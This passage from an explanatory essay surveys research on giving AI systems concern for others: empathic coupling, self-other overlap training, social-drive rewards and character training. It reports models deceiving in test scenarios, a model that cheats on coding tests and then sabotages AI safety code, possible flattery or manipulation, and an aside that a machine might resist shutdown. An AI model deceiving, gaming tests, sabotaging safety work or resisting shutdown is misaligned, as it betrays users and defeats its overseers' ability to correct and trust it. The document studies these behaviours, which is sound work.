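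*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) had already reported these results, along with similar ones in two worlds where agents could move around. In one, an agent fetched food for a partner too weak to move. The 2025 paper adds a more realistic test in which the possessor can't observe the partner's hunger directly. Each agent has an outward "expression", five numbers that depend on its internal state. The possessor learns to infer its own state from its own expression, then infers the partner's state from the partner's expression in the same way. The table shows the average number of steps both agents survived in a world where the possessor had to carry the food.

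| Possessor | After learning to read expressions | Without learning to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the partner's state | 342 | 295 |
| Shares the partner's state | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Reads and shares it | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Sharing the partner's state helped even when the possessor misread it. The researchers had not expected this and can't fully explain it. Reading expressions this way also works only because the two agents have identical bodies. An AI system that assumed people express hunger or pain as it does would badly misread them.

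The agents learned to recognize a partner's hunger, but the researchers built in the agents' concern for it by making the partner's hunger count in each agent's reward, with a weight of 0.5. An agent's own hunger therefore counts twice as much as its partner's, so it feeds itself first when both are hungry. A machine with its own health to protect might also resist being switched off.

It is also unclear whether a coupled agent has concern or is only relieving its own discomfort. In 1981, the American psychologist Daniel Batson and his team tested this distinction in people. Participants watched a woman who seemed to be getting electric shocks and were offered the chance to take her place. Some could easily leave instead. People who felt mainly distress tended to leave when they could, while those who felt sympathy for her tended to help anyway. The simulated agents could not look away, so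 they did not face this test. An agent that responds to its partner's expression might be as satisfied by covering the partner's face as by helping.

### Making "self" and "other" look alike inside a model

A second approach starts from brain scans. The brain's responses to one's own pain and to another person's pain overlap more in people who have given a kidney to a stranger than in other people, and there is some evidence that they overlap less in people with psychopathic traits. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues tried to create a similar overlap in language models.

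Researchers gave a model pairs of prompts that differed only in who they were about. In one prompt, the model plans to steal an object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob plans to steal the object and the model has to suggest a room to him. For each prompt, the model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer. The researchers trained the model to reduce the average squared difference between the two prompts' activations at one layer.

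In the main test, the model and Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is. The researchers count the answer as deceptive if the model sends him to the room with a cheap object. They also tried two new scenarios, a treasure hunt and an escape room. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers before and after training.

| Scenario | Mistral (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (27 billion) | CalmeRys (78 billion) |
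|---|---|---|---|
| Bob the burglar | 74 → 17 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 3 |
| Escape room | 99 → 59 | 99 → 7 | 100 → 0.5 |
| Treasure hunt | 100 → 99.7 | 100 → 0 | 99.6 → 0 |

These changes are large, given that asking the models to be honest with Bob had almost no effect. After training, the two bigger models scored slightly worse on a general test of ability. The smallest model became hardly any more honest in the treasure hunt. Its results on seven variations of the burglar story are hard to interpret, because it gave deceptive answers only 57% of the time before training, and picking a room at random would produce them 50% of the time.

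The bigger worry is that the models may have learned to answer honestly without any regard for Bob. A model asked to suggest a room to itself will presumably choose the one with the expensive object. If training makes it process "Bob" in such questions as though the word meant "you", it will send Bob there too. Carauleanu and colleagues found that the models could nearly always still tell Bob's point of view from their own, but their check covered only where Bob thought an object was, not what was good for him. A better test would use a case where what the model would choose for itself would be bad for Bob, for example because he is allergic to it.

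The researchers also trained a simulated agent that earned rewards for luring another agent into a trap. After overlap training, it behaved much more like an honest agent. This is encouraging because luring still earned rewards, but the simulated world contained only two agents and two landmarks. Carauleanu and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios are simple, and they want to test models that hide their intentions over long periods.

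Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many studies of AI misconduct that describe models in human terms need stronger evidence before anyone relies on them for important safety decisions. Their criticism is general, but it seems to apply here, where the human term "deception" refers to a choice between two rooms and "self-other overlap" refers to a distance between two lists of numbers.

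### Rewards modelled on human social drives

Steven Byrnes attributes people's social drives to brain circuits that reward them for certain thoughts about others. He wants researchers to work out what these circuits do and write reward functions that do the same for AI.

In two posts from November 2025, he described two such rewards. Sympathy reward makes it pleasant to think that someone you like is happy, and unpleasant to think that they are suffering. Approval reward makes it pleasant to think that other people think well of you, especially people you admire. A woman who finds a wallet in an empty street might return it partly because she imagines her friends' approval, even if she never tells them. Lykken similarly hoped that a fearless boy could learn to take pride in being honest.

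Both rewards have side effects. A person who feels bad when he thinks about refugees can feel better by helping them, thinking about something else or deciding they don't matter, so the same drive can lead to compassion or dehumanisation. Approval reward can make people conform to bad norms or chase status. An AI system might learn to flatter people or manipulate them into approving of it.

Nobody has built a working system from this theory. Neuroscientists don't know the circuits in enough detail to copy them. A programmer would also need a way to detect the thought that a particular person is suffering in a system that has formed its own concepts, and Byrnes does not claim to have solved this. If he is right about sympathy reward, it would sometimes fail Batson's test, because looking away can be the easiest way to feel better. Approval reward might help in those cases if the system expected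 people to disapprove of looking away.

### The objection that empathy is partial

The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Against Empathy* (2016) that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. People empathize more with those who are nearby, attractive or similar to themselves, and more with one named child than with a thousand anonymous ones. Bloom describes an experiment in which Batson's team told participants about a ten-year-old girl on a waiting list for medical treatment. Participants who were asked to imagine how she felt were more likely to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim.

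The simulated possessor would have the same fault in a world with more agents. If it shared only its partner's hunger, it would let any number of others starve rather than let its partner go hungry.

Designers could reply that they can choose how much weight a machine gives to each person's suffering, whereas evolution and upbringing set those weights in people. A machine could give everyone's suffering the same weight. This answers the charge of favouritism, but someone would still have to decide whether animals and future people count, and how much.

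Others reply that feeling for individuals may help people develop wider concern. In 2016, Charlie Crimston and colleagues found that people with more empathic concern tended to extend moral regard to a wider range of beings. The study relied on questionnaires, so it can't show that feeling for a few people leads anyone to care about the rest. Bloom himself favors compassion, by which he means wanting others to be well without catching their distress. His objection is therefore a good reason not to copy human empathy too closely, but it doesn't support building AI systems that lack concern.

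### Training a kinder character

Companies that make chatbots use "character training" to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, but don't publish the full details. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues produced the first open version in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained three small models to take on each of 11 characters, including a "loving" one that cares deeply about all living beings.

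For each character, the researchers wrote roughly ten first-person statements. A larger model then answered questions in that character, and the researchers trained the small model to favor these answers over its own. Finally, the small model generated 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those.

To test whether the character was more than an act, the researchers told the models to stop role-playing and answer as themselves. A separate program then tried to identify the character from the answer. On average, it did better with trained characters than with characters created by instructions alone. In another test, the trained model continued a conversation that the original model had begun in its ordinary voice. The trained model usually returned to its new character, and the program's scores were 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1,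 compared with 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without the final stage.

This is better than Lulla's result with kind instructions, which left chatbots roughly neutral. But Maiya and colleagues describe the method as changing the manner of an answer more than its content. When someone asks where to buy steroids, the original model refuses bluntly and the loving one gently suggests something healthier. A loving tone doesn't establish concern, since a manipulative person can adopt one too. The tests show that the tone persists, but none of them measures whether the model would give up success at a task to avoid hurting someone. The same method produced a character that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice, so the persistence of a character is not evidence that it is good.

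### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on how a model can develop a bad character by accident. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it for passing tests on tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program before the tests ran, so that no test could fail. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

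The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat conversations. Afterwards, it behaved well in chats like those used in training but still misbehaved when it worked on tasks by itself.

Rewording the training instructions to permit cheating worked much better. The model cheated just as much, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This was probably because cheating with permission, like writing flawed code requested for a security class, did not imply a bad character.

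In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results in a different model, Llama 3.3, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The models that learned to cheat became worse in other ways, while those that were given permission to cheat behaved about as well as models that never learned to. But Jose and Stastny also cite a replication led by Satvik Golechha of the UK's AI Security Institute, which found no measurable benefit from permission in the models it tested. Anthropic, writing about a separate study of the technique, acknowledges that effective wording may be hard to choose in advance and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

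Even when permission works, it only stops one kind of training from making the model worse, and doesn't add to whatever concern for people the model already had. It also depends on developers noticing that a task rewards cheating, since they have to change the instructions for that task.

Jose and Stastny tried to remove this dependence by changing the model's beliefs beforehand. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating on tests as a useful way to find flaws in them. The model then said that cheating was compatible with good behaviour, and it kept saying so more often than the original model when challenged in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, the opposite of what its stated beliefs would have suggested. Its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to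 0.36 for the others.
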